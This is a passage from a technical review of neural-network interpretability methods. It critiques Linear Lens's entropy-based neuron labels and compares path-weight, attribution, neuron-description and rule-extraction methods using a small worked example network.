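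Linear Lens compares each neuron only with the others in its layer, so it would also help to know what entropy to expect by chance. If five inputs have similar average sizes and their weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, the average entropy is about 1.4, equivalent to roughly four features. An untrained layer would therefore look polysemantic too. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025), which studies image networks, accounts for this by comparing each of its three scores with scores from randomised data. It then multiplies the results, so a neuron counts as strongly polysemantic only if all three are high.

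The word "polysemantic" is also a problem because researchers who study image and language networks usually use it for a neuron with several meanings. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), for example, calls a neuron polysemantic if the examples that activate it divide into groups with different meanings. A neuron that detects hot afternoons needs both temperature and the hour, but it has only one meaning. Entropy reflects how many inputs contribute to a neuron's sum, so it can't distinguish this neuron from one that responds to two unrelated things.

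### The synthetic test

Danish and colleagues also tested the rule on a network whose neurons have known roles. They set the weights of four hidden neurons by hand, with eight inputs drawn from the same distribution. Neuron p1 depends almost entirely on x1, which has a weight of 2.5, while three other inputs have weights of 0.05 each. Neuron p2 depends similarly on x2, p3 gives x1 and x2 similar weights, and p4 spreads its weights over all eight inputs. The researchers then trained the network for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and calculated the entropies.

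| Neuron | Largest shares | Entropy | Equivalent number of features | z-score | Published label | Label under the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.954 | 0.26 | 1.3 | −0.88 | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| p2 | 0.937 | 0.33 | 1.4 | −0.78 | Monosemantic | Polysemantic |
| p3 | 0.497, 0.452 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.05 | Polysemantic | Polysemantic |
| p4 | 0.168, 0.146, 0.138 | 2.06 | 7.9 | 1.62 | Dead | Polysemantic |

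All four z-scores lie between −1.645 and 1.645, so the rule labels every neuron polysemantic. The published labels match the design but not the rule. No four entropies could produce them, because the squared z-scores of four neurons add up to 4, and the published labels require three neurons beyond the cutoffs, which would need a total of at least 8.1.

The test does show that the shares and entropies give sensible results. The entropies rank the neurons correctly, and the equivalent numbers of features are close to those the researchers built in. A simple absolute cutoff would have worked as well. In an illustration earlier in the paper, Danish and colleagues treat a share above 0.8 as the sign of a monosemantic neuron, and that criterion picks out p1 and p2.

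Even so, the test mainly checks the arithmetic. The shares are calculated from weights that the researchers chose and that one epoch of training hardly changed. The largest share of p1 was 0.943 with the chosen weights and 0.954 after training. A harder test would be to train a network from random weights on data that require particular intermediate quantities, then see whether the method finds them.

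### "Dead" neurons can be active

Most researchers call a ReLU neuron "dead" if it outputs 0 for every input, but in Linear Lens the word means that the neuron's influences are spread unusually evenly. Danish and colleagues explain this and warn that such neurons can still affect forecasts. But they also describe neuron 8 of Residence 2 as inactive, unresponsive to every input, and a possible candidate for removal. Its shares don't support that description, because a neuron that draws equally on five features can have a large and useful output.

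The rule can't detect inactivity because it ignores the bias. If the bias of h3 were −10 instead of −1, h3 would be inactive for every input between 0 and 4, but its shares, entropy and label would stay the same. The rule also ignores the overall size of the weights, so dividing all of a neuron's weights by 1,000 would make its response to the inputs negligible without changing its label. Danish and colleagues expect inactive neurons to show up through "low or diffuse influence patterns", but dividing by the total hides whether the influence is low.

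Anyone looking for dead neurons in the ordinary sense can simply count how often each neuron's activation is above 0.

### The regression check

For each polysemantic neuron, Linear Lens then selects the features whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.15, and fits a linear regression that predicts the neuron's pre-activation from those features alone. R² is the fraction of the variation in the pre-activation that the regression accounts for. Danish and colleagues take a high R² as confirmation that the selected features drive the neuron, but they report no R² values.

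In the first layer of a plain network, the pre-activation is a linear function of the inputs, so a regression on all the features would have an R² of exactly 1. If the inputs are independent, we can calculate R² for a smaller set from the weights and the variance of each input. The designed weights of p3 are 1.4 and 1.3 for the two main inputs and 0.10 and 0.05 for two others, which gives an R² of 0.997 for the main two. A low R² in this layer can only mean that the selection leaves out features that matter. The paper also gives nonlinear interactions as a possible explanation, but a weighted sum has none.

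A high R² can be misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose a neuron has a nonzero weight only for temperature. In a place with cold winters, the day of the year would still predict the neuron's pre-activation fairly well. Inspecting the weights would show that the neuron doesn't use the day of the year.

### Does the activation function preserve the order of contributions?

Linear Lens studies pre-activations, but the later layers receive activations. To connect the two, Danish and colleagues point out that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh are monotonic, so a larger input never gives a smaller output. They conclude that if one feature contributes more than another before the activation function, it also contributes more after it.

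Monotonicity doesn't let us apply the activation function to each product separately, because the function acts on their sum. At (2, 1, 1), h2 computes ReLU(2 + 1 − 1), not ReLU(2) for temperature and ReLU(1) for the hour. Monotonicity does guarantee that if h2 has a higher pre-activation for one sample than for another, its activation is at least as high.

The input with the larger absolute product can have the smaller effect on a neuron's activation. Suppose the hour is 2 and recent use is 4. Then h3 has a pre-activation of 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, with absolute products of 4 for recent use and 2 for the hour. Setting recent use to 0 makes the pre-activation −3, so the activation falls by 1, from 1 to 0. Setting the hour to 0 makes the pre-activation 3, so the activation rises by 2, from 1 to 3.

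Danish and colleagues later qualify the argument. They say that monotonic functions often preserve the order where a neuron is active but can flatten values elsewhere, and they give this as a reason to work with pre-activations. ReLU preserves the order where a neuron is active for a simpler reason, since an active neuron outputs its pre-activation unchanged.

The rule could be improved by averaging only over samples that activate the neuron. The averages in the first step also include samples for which the neuron is inactive and passes on nothing. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, those averages give the hour and recent use half of h3's share each. Averaging only over the 28% of inputs that activate h3 gives recent use three quarters and the hour one quarter, because h3 is active only when recent use is high and the hour is low.

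### Roles that include signs and outputs

The absolute shares also don't show whether an input raises or lowers a neuron's activation. A later hour raises h2 and lowers h3, but the hour's share is positive in both. *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) keeps the sign by describing each hidden neuron with a list of correlations between its activation and each input, then each output. These show what the neuron responds to and what tends to happen to the output when it is active. The table compares these correlations with Linear Lens's shares, again for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4.

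| Neuron | Shares of temperature, hour, recent use | Correlations with the same inputs | Correlation with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.79 |
| h2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0.42 |
| h3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, −0.52, 0.52 | 0.48 |

The correlations show that h3 compares recent use with the hour, while the shares suggest that it adds them.

The last column gives a correlation of 0.42 between h2 and the forecast, but the average effect of h2 on the forecast is about zero. When g1 and g2 are both active, as they are at (2, 1, 1), each extra unit of h2 lowers the forecast by 1. When g1 is inactive, which happens for half of the inputs, each extra unit raises it by 1. The correlation is positive because temperature raises both h2 and the forecast, and it raises the forecast mostly through paths that don't include h2. Correlations are therefore a good description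 of when a neuron is active but weak evidence of what it causes.

Watanabe groups neurons with similar lists by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups, so a reader can choose how many groups to look at. Two lists that differ only in having every sign reversed count as the same role, because a later layer can reverse a neuron's sign with a negative weight. In a network that predicts the prices of taro, radish and carrots from the previous 36 months of prices, one group was most strongly correlated with prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier. This looks like a seasonal pattern, which is easier to understand than 108 separate weights for each neuron.

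An earlier method measures effects by intervention. *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2018) uses it to split a network into tasks. The method replaces one input with its average value in every sample and records how much each hidden neuron changes. It then replaces each hidden neuron's activation with its average and records how much each output changes. These effects have no sign, which is why Watanabe switched to correlations, but measuring them by intervention avoids mistaking a shared cause for an effect.

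Replacing an input with its average also avoids a problem with absolute products. If recent use were 4 in every sample, it would have the largest share of h3 under Linear Lens, although it could not explain any difference between samples. Replacing it with its average would change nothing, so its effect would be zero. To test the method, Watanabe and colleagues trained a network on combined data from three separate networks, and the method sorted its hidden neurons into three groups that mostly matched the originals. However, the user must set the number of tasks, and the paper gives no method for choosing it.

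Neurons' effects on the output can suggest a role for them even when their responses to input features show no clear pattern. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) gave a small network one feature at a time and measured what its polysemantic neurons together added to the output. For most features, this contribution started near 0 and rose gently, with a slope of 0.09 to 0.16. The paper interprets this as a small correction for how likely each feature is to be real. Measuring the neurons' entropy would show only that they respond to many features.

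### Describing the whole range of activations

In image and language networks, the inputs are pixels or pieces of words, so it is hard to tell a neuron's role from its weights. Researchers instead try to describe the role in words, often by examining the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether those inputs are enough to describe a neuron's role. They set each neuron in an image classifier to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the accuracy and error changed for each image.

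On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%. A description based on a few of the strongest examples therefore leaves out most of what the neuron does. For example, one neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but also moderately to dogs and similar animals.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe each neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, fitted to its activations on all the images. On images not used for fitting, the activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. They also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's behaviour, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always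 using the neuron's average. Their descriptions scored 0.07 and the best earlier method scored 0.02, so even the better descriptions miss nearly all of the neuron's effect.

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give each neuron in a language model several descriptions. PRISM collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters by meaning, and uses a language model to describe each cluster. If the five descriptions are very different, the neuron is polysemantic. This test is closer to the usual meaning of "polysemantic" than an entropy of weights is, though it still relies on the strongest activations.

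Kopf and colleagues scored each description by generating texts about the concept it described and measuring how reliably the neuron was more active on them than on random texts. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions per neuron scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for an established method that gives one description per neuron. But the average over all five was only 0.65, so much of the advantage may come from taking the best of five descriptions.

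### Checking the scores themselves

These studies score descriptions in different ways, and a score can mislead. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give the example of a neuron that activates only for pets. "Animal" scores as high as "pet" if we check only whether the images that activate the neuron show the concept, and so does "dog" if we check only whether images of the concept activate the neuron.

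They turned this into two tests. Both start from a correct description and a list of the inputs that match it. The missing labels test removes a random half of the list to imitate a description that is too specific. The extra labels test adds random inputs to double the list, to imitate a description that is too general. A useful score should fall in both tests. The researchers tried 18 scores on neurons from image and language networks, and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons in every test.

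Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows results on real neurons for two of these scores and four that failed. The last column comes from a separate experiment on neurons whose correct descriptions are known. In that column, 1 means every correct description outscored every incorrect one, and random guessing gives about 0.

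| Score | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Known neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between concept and activation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1, which combines the two checks below | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Do strongly activating inputs show the concept? (recall) | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Do inputs with the concept activate the neuron? (precision) | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Difference in average activation with and without the concept | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
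| Correlation on a sample that is half top activations | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

The third row is the common practice of showing people a neuron's top examples and asking whether the description fits. This test never detected that a description was too general. In the last row, even correlation fails when half of the sample consists of top activations. Oikarinen and colleagues trace most of the failures to rare concepts. If a neuron is active for one input in a thousand, many scores depend almost entirely on the other 999.

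They also find that scores based on generated examples of a concept favor overly specific descriptions, because the generated examples don't show which other inputs also contain the concept. This applies to PRISM's scores. Linear Lens's regression check has the opposite bias. Adding a feature to a regression never lowers R² on the same data, so the check can detect when a description omits an important feature but not when it includes an irrelevant one.

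Passing both tests is only a minimum requirement, and Oikarinen and colleagues add that a description should be scored on separate data from the data used to find it. Otherwise, it can fit those examples by luck. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats the search for a description as machine learning in reverse, and uses the comparison to derive formal guarantees of when a description is faithful.

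Correlation is easy to apply to a small network. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, describing h2 as a temperature neuron scores 0.71, while "temperature plus hour" scores 0.999. Describing h3 as "recent use minus hour" scores only 0.74 because it omits the threshold that keeps h3 inactive most of the time. "The amount by which recent use exceeds the hour by more than 1" is h3's formula in words, so it scores exactly 1.

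## Following influence through later layers

A neuron in a later layer receives the activations of the previous layer, not the input features. To connect that neuron to temperature or the hour, we have to chain together one step for each layer.

A path is a chain of connections from an input to the output. In the example network, one path runs from temperature through h1 and g1 to the output, with weights of 1, 1 and 2. While h1 and g1 are both active, raising temperature by 1 raises the output by 1·1·2 = 2 along this path. While either neuron is inactive, temperature has no effect on the output along this path.

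If every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, the number of paths to an output is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of neurons in each hidden layer. The example network, with three inputs and hidden layers of three and two neurons, has 18 paths, though only seven have no zero weight. The largest spam network in Barua and colleagues' study has 1,110 weights and biases but 57·16·8·4 = 29,184 paths to each output. Adding another hidden layer of four neurons after the last one would add only 20 weights and biases but quadruple the number of paths.

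Adding up the paths is easy because the matrix multiplications that give a region's formula do it layer by layer, without listing each path. Summarising the paths for a reader without hiding something important is harder.

### Multiplying weights along paths

Garson's method, published in 1991, is an early summary for networks with one hidden layer. It divides each input's absolute weight into a hidden neuron by the total of all the absolute weights into that neuron. It then multiplies this share by the neuron's absolute output weight and adds the results over all the hidden neurons. The formula, as given in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a study of biomass processing, amounts to:

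importance of input i = Σ_j (|w_ij| / Σ_k |w_kj|)·|v_j|, divided by the same sum for all inputs

Here w_ij is the weight from input i to hidden neuron j, and v_j is the weight from that neuron to the output. The result lies between 0 and 1, so it can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, according to RDocumentation, a reference site for the R programming language. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* extends the method to two hidden layers, but the result still doesn't show the direction of an input's influence.

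Olden's method, also called the connection weights method, multiplies the weights along each path, keeping their signs, and adds the products. *Exploring machine learning strategies for predicting cardiovascular disease risk factors* notes that it can work through several layers. The table shows the results of both methods for the example network, with Garson's calculation of shares repeated at the second layer.

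| Measure | Temperature | Hour | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garson | 58% | 33% | 8% |
| Olden | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity at (2, 1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity at (2, 3, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Olden's scores are the input coefficients in x1 − 2·x2 + x3 + 2, the formula that remains after removing the ReLUs from the example network. The scores match the coefficients of the ReLU-free formula in any ReLU network, because adding up the weight products is the same as multiplying the weight matrices. They are therefore exact sensitivities when every neuron is active, which is the case for 23% of inputs in the example. For other inputs, they also count paths through inactive neurons, which contribute nothing to the output.

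Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested such methods on simulated data in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*. Because they defined the relationships in the data themselves, they could compare each method's ranking of the inputs with the correct one. An earlier comparison had used real ecological data, for which nobody knew the true importance of each input. The average similarity to the correct ranking was 0.92 for signed weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although it was the most common in ecology. It is still used, for example in *Modeling the relationship between residents’ happiness and human settlement quality* (2026).

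This is good evidence against discarding signs, as Garson's method does. When an input raises the output through one neuron and lowers it through another, the method adds the two effects as if they reinforced each other.

Olden's method uses signed weights, which fail badly on some relationships, although Olden and colleagues say that their comparison generalises to other data. A network with one input can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The weight products are 1 and −1, which sum to 0, so Olden's method gives the only input an importance of 0. The same problem affects any input that lowers the output over part of its range and raises it over the rest, as the hour does in the example.

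Both methods use weights without input values, so their scores also depend on the inputs' units. If we measured an input in minutes instead of hours, its weights would have to be 60 times smaller to give the same output, and its importance score would shrink. The inputs should therefore be on comparable scales before we compare their scores.

### From the whole network to one prediction

Garson's and Olden's scores are the same for every prediction. Palczewska, Markowska-Kaczmar and Neagu (2021), in *Interpreting Neural Networks Prediction for a Single Instance*, object that this is too coarse for medicine, where two patients can face the same risk for different reasons. They also say that no method existed for explaining a single prediction of a neural network, although LRP, which does this, had been published six years earlier. They train a random forest to imitate the network and calculate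 contributions from the forest. This gives an answer for each case, but it traces influence through the forest instead of the network's neurons.

A simpler approach is to keep Olden's sum but leave out the inactive paths. LICON, a 2016 method that Dietl, Kasneci and colleagues (2020) describe in *PLAY*, does this in effect. It starts with an influence of 1 for each input. At each neuron, it multiplies the incoming influences by the weights and by the slope of the activation function, then adds them. The slope of a ReLU is 1 or 0, so only active paths count and the result is the sensitivity. At (2, 1, 1), LICON gives influences of 1, −1 and 0.

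Dietl and colleagues propose a method, PLAY, that repeats this calculation for several values of each input and reports the mean and variance. Suppose temperature stays at 2 and recent use at 1 while the hour takes six evenly spaced values from 0 to 4. The hour's influence is −1 three times and +1 three times, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. The hour would look irrelevant from the mean alone, but the variance shows that its effect changes.

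Dietl and colleagues' test on artificial data was less encouraging. Five inputs had correlations of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with the output, and PLAY gave them mean influences of 0.91, 0.90, 0.69, 0.48 and −1. The order is correct by signed value, but the irrelevant input ranks first by absolute value. They acknowledge that both PLAY and LICON overestimated this input's influence.

### Linear Lens's labels for later layers

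Linear Lens reuses its first-layer role rule in the later layers, with the previous layer's activations in place of the input features. The entropy cutoffs are also the same, but the labels are different:

- A unimodal neuron depends mainly on one earlier neuron, which itself responds to one feature.
- A multimodal neuron combines several earlier neurons.
- A muted neuron has no clear main source.
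- A compositional neuron combines several of these influences in the final layer.

The labels pass from layer to layer. Danish and colleagues give the example of a second-layer neuron that draws 85% of its activation from a first-layer temperature neuron. They call this neuron unimodal and trace it to temperature. If it dominates a third-layer neuron, that neuron also counts as a temperature neuron.

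The entropy calculation measures only how concentrated a neuron's sources are. A neuron that depends on a single polysemantic neuron would have low entropy and be labeled unimodal, even though several features influence it.

The researchers applied the labels to two-layer networks for four buildings and three-layer networks for six others, with four network widths for each building. The last layer always had 24 neurons. The table shows the range of results.

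| Networks | Layer | Unimodal | Multimodal | Muted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | Second | 17–25% | 50–79% | 4–25% |
| Three layers | Second | 10–19% | 78–88% | 1–6% |
| Three layers | Third | 17–29% | 58–79% | 4–12% |

According to the paper's abstract, over 90% of neurons in deeper layers are multimodal, but none of the reported layers reaches that figure. Some results are also impossible under the published cutoffs. As in the first layer, the cutoffs limit how many neurons can lie beyond them. In a layer of 24, at most eight can, so at least 16 must be multimodal. In 12 of the 40 networks, the last layer has fewer than 16. The widest network for House 1, for instance, has six unimodal, 12 multimodal and six muted neurons. The researchers must have used some other rule or made a mistake, so these counts are weak evidence about what the networks learned.

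The compositional counts are harder still to interpret. Danish and colleagues define a final-layer neuron as compositional based on how it combines its sources, but then describe compositional neurons as the ones that contribute directly to the forecast. They report that between 7 and 13 of the last 24 neurons in the two-layer networks contribute directly, without giving the cutoff they used.

Two more tables in the paper are meant to explain individual forecasts. Each row lists a feature or combination of features, its path through one neuron per layer, and a rating of its influence on the output. For Residence 1, temperature passes through neurons 1, 13 and 23 and has a very strong influence on the forecast.

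The formula averages over the dataset at every layer, so no step in these traces is specific to one prediction. The "forecast" is one of the network's outputs, such as energy use in the next hour, rather than its value on a particular day. Applying the formula to a single sample would fix this, but the paper reports no such results. In the Residence 1 trace, neuron 24 in the third layer is both unimodal for the day of the year and multimodal for a combination of three features. Neuron 22 in the second layer is both multimodal and muted.

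### When an input cancels out

Even with consistent labels and a single prediction, absolute shares can point to the wrong input. At (2, 1, 1), g1 receives +2 from h1 and −2 from h2, so each has half of the absolute share. Temperature supplies all of h1 and two thirds of h2, and the hour supplies the other third of h2. Multiplying the shares gives:

- Temperature: 0.5·1 + 0.5·0.67 = 83%
- Hour: 0.5·0.33 = 17%

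But within this region, temperature's effects through h1 and h2 cancel, leaving g1 = 2 − x2. The only input that affects g1 here is x2, which has 17% of the share.

The same calculation is still misleading when averaged over a dataset. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, it attributes 70% of g1 to temperature and 30% to the hour. But g1 is inactive for half of those inputs and depends only on the hour for another 47%. It responds to temperature for only the remaining 3%, when h2 is inactive.

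A large majority share doesn't guarantee the right label either. Suppose a = x1 and b = ReLU(10·x1 − 19) are first-layer neurons, where x1 is temperature, and a second-layer neuron computes ReLU(10·a − b). At a temperature of 2, a contributes 20 and b contributes −1, so a has 95% of the absolute share. Both sources are temperature neurons, but the second-layer neuron doesn't respond to temperature changes above 1.9. Its activation stays at 19 because b cancels any further rise in a, so the label "temperature neuron" would be misleading in that range.

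Signed path contributions avoid this problem. Each one is the input's value multiplied by the weights along the path, or zero if any neuron on the path is inactive. The table lists the paths at (2, 1, 1).

| Path to the output | Product of weights | Input value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, h1, g1 | 2 | 2 | +4 |
| Temperature, h2, g1 | −2 | 2 | −4 |
| Temperature, h2, g2 | 1 | 2 | +2 |
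| Hour, h2, g1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Hour, h2, g2 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Hour, h3, g2 | −1 | 1 | 0 (h3 inactive) |
| Recent use, h3, g2 | 1 | 1 | 0 (h3 inactive) |

Temperature's three paths add up to +2 and the hour's paths add up to −1, as in the region's formula. The biases add the remaining 3, for a forecast of 4.

The drawback is that individual contributions can be much larger than their sum. Here, their absolute sizes add up to 13, but their signed total is 1. The two largest paths alone, +4 and −4, would cancel out. Keeping only the largest positive path would double temperature's contribution.

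The gap between the combined size of the path products, ignoring sign, and their net total tends to grow with the number of paths. In the spam network, each input has 16·8·4 = 512 paths to an output. If every neuron were active and every weight were randomly +1 or −1, the product of the weights along each path would also be +1 or −1. The 512 products would typically add up to about +23 or −23, so over 95% of their combined size would cancel.

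So labels and absolute shares are not enough to trace influence from one layer to the next. A label leaves out the signs and slopes that determine whether two influences will cancel, and these cannot be recovered in later layers. It is safer to combine the signed paths first and summarise afterwards. For g1, this means working out the formula 2 − x2 and then calculating shares, which gives the hour 100%.

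Linear Lens's synthetic test could not have revealed the problem. Its network has a single hidden layer, and all the weights the researchers chose are positive, so no two paths from the same input have opposite signs.

### Grouping contributions into patterns

In a network with hundreds of hidden neurons, even a list of one signed contribution per neuron is long. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, shorten it by looking for groups of neurons that often contribute together. Their method, CODEC, works in three steps:

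1. For each input, choose one number to explain. For an image classifier, this is usually the highest class score.
2. Use a version of integrated gradients to calculate each hidden neuron's contribution to that number. In image networks, CODEC adds up the contributions of all the neurons in a channel, which apply the same weights at different places in the image.
3. Train a sparse autoencoder on the contributions from many inputs. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct its data from a small number of patterns at a time. CODEC calls each pattern a mode, and a mode gives every channel a weight.

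Applied to ResNet-50, an image classifier, using 50,000 images from 1,000 classes, CODEC found modes that accounted for 85% of the variation in the contributions, averaged over the layers. These modes matched the image classes more closely than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers, although the autoencoder never received the class labels.

To test whether the network relies on the modes, Melander and colleagues found the mode that best matched each class and changed the channels with the largest weights in it. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two modes that best matched the black widow spider, sharply reduced accuracy on that class but hardly changed accuracy on others. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise the chosen class and little else. Across all the classes, they could stop the network recognising a class by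 removing fewer channels when they used contribution modes than when they used activation modes.

These experiments are much stronger evidence than a match between a mode and a label, because the researchers changed the network and observed the result. However, they appear to have used the same images to learn the modes and to test them, so the effects could be weaker on new images. The method also worked less well on a vision transformer, though contribution modes still did better there than activation modes.

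CODEC also compared channels' positive and negative contributions to the class score. In the early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This correlation weakened in later layers, where each channel increasingly pushed the class score in only one direction. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both positive and negative contributions to remove the strong correlations between neighbouring parts of an image.

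Network structure may be part of the reason. In the example network, h2 lowers the output through g1 and raises it through g2. g1 and g2 each reach the output through a single weight, so neither can have contributions of both signs. Neurons nearer the output generally have fewer routes along which their effects can cancel. If the finding carries over to small networks, absolute shares would be most misleading for the early layers.

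The modes leave out most of this conflict because CODEC learns them only from positive contributions. In the example network, with a reference of zero, the conductance of h1 is 4 and that of h2 is −2. Keeping only the positive part would leave 4, twice the output difference of 2 that the contributions should explain. The researchers mention adding negative contributions as future work. That addition seems essential for a forecast, where a reader wants to know what lowered the value as well as what raised it.

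Melander and colleagues also used CODEC on much smaller networks that predict how cells in the retina respond to natural scenes. These networks have three layers, with eight channels in each of the first two. A cell's sensitivity to the image depended on which combination of modes was active, so a single description of what the cell responds to would miss part of its behaviour, just as one formula can't describe the example network in every region.

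Attribution graphs apply the same idea to a single prompt in a language model. They link the words of the prompt to the possible next words through the neurons that contribute most, and give each link a signed weight. People used to group and label the neurons by hand, but *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. It groups neurons that respond to the same words and have similar effects on the output, and separates neurons with opposite effects. Language models then write and score a description of each group. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut this to 52.7%, while switching off a group that suppressed southern capitals raised it to 98.4%.

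## Turning a trace into symbols and rules

A group label such as "Dallas Texas" is easier to understand than the numbers behind it. Other methods turn a trace into a table of symbols, a set of rules or a logical formula. People call all three "symbolic", but they offer very different guarantees. The table gives an example of each for the example network, where "high" means a forecast of at least 3. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 4, 78% of forecasts are high.

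| Kind | Example | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Table of symbols | h2: temperature ★★★, hour ★★, recent use ◦ | Nothing about the forecast |
| Rules that imitate the network | High if temperature is at least 1, otherwise low | Agrees with the network for 86% of inputs, without showing which ones |
| Formula that implies the prediction | If temperature is at least 2, the forecast is high | Always correct where it applies, which is half of the inputs |

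The imitating rule covers every input but is sometimes wrong. For example, it outputs "high" at (1.5, 2, 1), although the forecast is 2.5. The formula in the last row is never wrong, but it doesn't cover inputs where temperature is below 2.

### Stars in place of numbers

Linear Lens summarizes each layer in a Qualitative Symbolic Matrix, which has a row for each neuron and a column for each input. Danish and colleagues define each entry as the input's absolute share of the neuron, then replace the number with a symbol: three stars for very strong, two for strong, one for moderate and a circle for weak. When they grade paths through later layers, they give the three star levels approximate values of 60%, 30% and 10%.

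The table does this for the example's first layer at (2, 1, 1), using the nearest percentage. The last two columns are not part of Linear Lens.

| Neuron | Temperature | Hour | Recent use | Active when | State at (2, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | ★★★ | ◦ | ◦ | x1 > 0 | Active |
| h2 | ★★★ | ★★ | ◦ | x1 + x2 > 1 | Active |
| h3 | ◦ | ★★★ | ★★★ | x3 − x2 > 1 | Inactive |

The stars show which inputs feed each neuron, so they can reveal, for example, that no neuron uses an input that should matter. Like the shares they are based on, they leave out the signs, the biases and whether each neuron is active. If h3 were ReLU(x2 + x3 + 1), its row of stars would be the same, but its activation would be 3 instead of 0 and the forecast would be 7 instead of 4.

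The "active when" column restores the missing information with one short inequality per neuron. With dozens of inputs and fractional weights, the inequalities would be much longer, so stars save space, but adding a plus or minus sign next to each star would take up very little.

More basically, the matrix that Danish and colleagues publish doesn't describe a layer, because its 32 neurons come from 30 different combinations of building and network type. Some rows also can't be rounded shares. One has a circle for all six inputs, but if six shares add up to 100%, at least one must be about 17% or more, which is above the one-star level. Another row has stars worth about 130%. In the trace for Residence 1, the stars for the 12 paths add up to about 280% of one forecast. Readers therefore can't estimate the shares from the stars, even roughly.

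### Decision trees from activations

A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result determines the next test. Seidel and Borghoff (2025), in *Deriving equivalent symbol-based decision models from feedforward neural networks*, illustrate this with a tree that classifies landscapes. The tree first tests temperature. In warm places, humidity then separates mangrove, jungle and savannah. In cool places, steep ground means mountains, and on flat ground humidity separates swamp, forest and steppe.

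Seidel and Borghoff want to derive such trees from a network's activations. To connect the trees to the activations, they treat a symbol as a filler in a role, an idea from the cognitive scientists Smolensky and Legendre. In the word "moon", the letters are the fillers and their positions are the roles. Each letter is a list of three binary numbers and each position a list of four. Multiplying every number in a letter's list by every number in its position's list gives a three-by-four table, and the sum of the four tables represents the word. Without the roles, "moon" and "mono" would have the same representation. In a network, the role is what an input neuron encodes, such as temperature, and the filler is its value, such as "warm".

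The method derives a path through the tree for one case at a time:

1. Run the network on the case and record every activation.
2. Multiply each activation in the last hidden layer by its weight into the output. Keep the neuron if the product is a large enough fraction of the output's weighted sum and also exceeds a small fixed cutoff.
3. Apply the same test to the neurons that feed the ones kept, and continue back to the inputs.
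4. Turn each neuron kept into a branch of the path, labelled with the input values that matter to it.

A program then merges the paths for many cases into one tree.

For (2, 1, 1), suppose we set the threshold at 30%, compare the products by size and leave out the biases. We keep g1 and g2 for the output, h2 for both g1 and g2, and h1 for g1 only. We drop h3 because its activation is 0. Temperature is well above the threshold, and the hour is just above it, with a one-third share of h2. The path is therefore "temperature 2 and hour 1 give a forecast of 4". With a threshold of 40%, the hour would drop out too.

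Neither version is true in general, because a recent use above 2 would activate h3 and change the forecast.

The landscape example has a similar problem. Seidel and Borghoff code flat ground as 0, and 0 times any weight is 0, so flatness can never pass the threshold. Yet their tree uses flatness to separate a swamp from a mountain.

Seidel and Borghoff built a working prototype that reads saved networks, including ones for images, and has sliders for the thresholds. They note that stricter settings give clearer paths but lower accuracy. They don't report how large the trees are or how often they agree with the original networks, and leave such measurements to future work. The paper therefore doesn't show that the trees match the networks, despite the word "equivalent" in its title.

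### Rules learned by imitation

A more common approach is to ignore the hidden neurons and train a decision tree on the network's predictions. Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026), in *From MLPs to Logic*, do this for two medical datasets. They turn every route from the top of the tree to a final answer into a rule, such as "if these three measurements are above these values, the tumour is malignant". They got 14 rules for breast cancer, where each case has 30 measurements, and 31 for diabetes.

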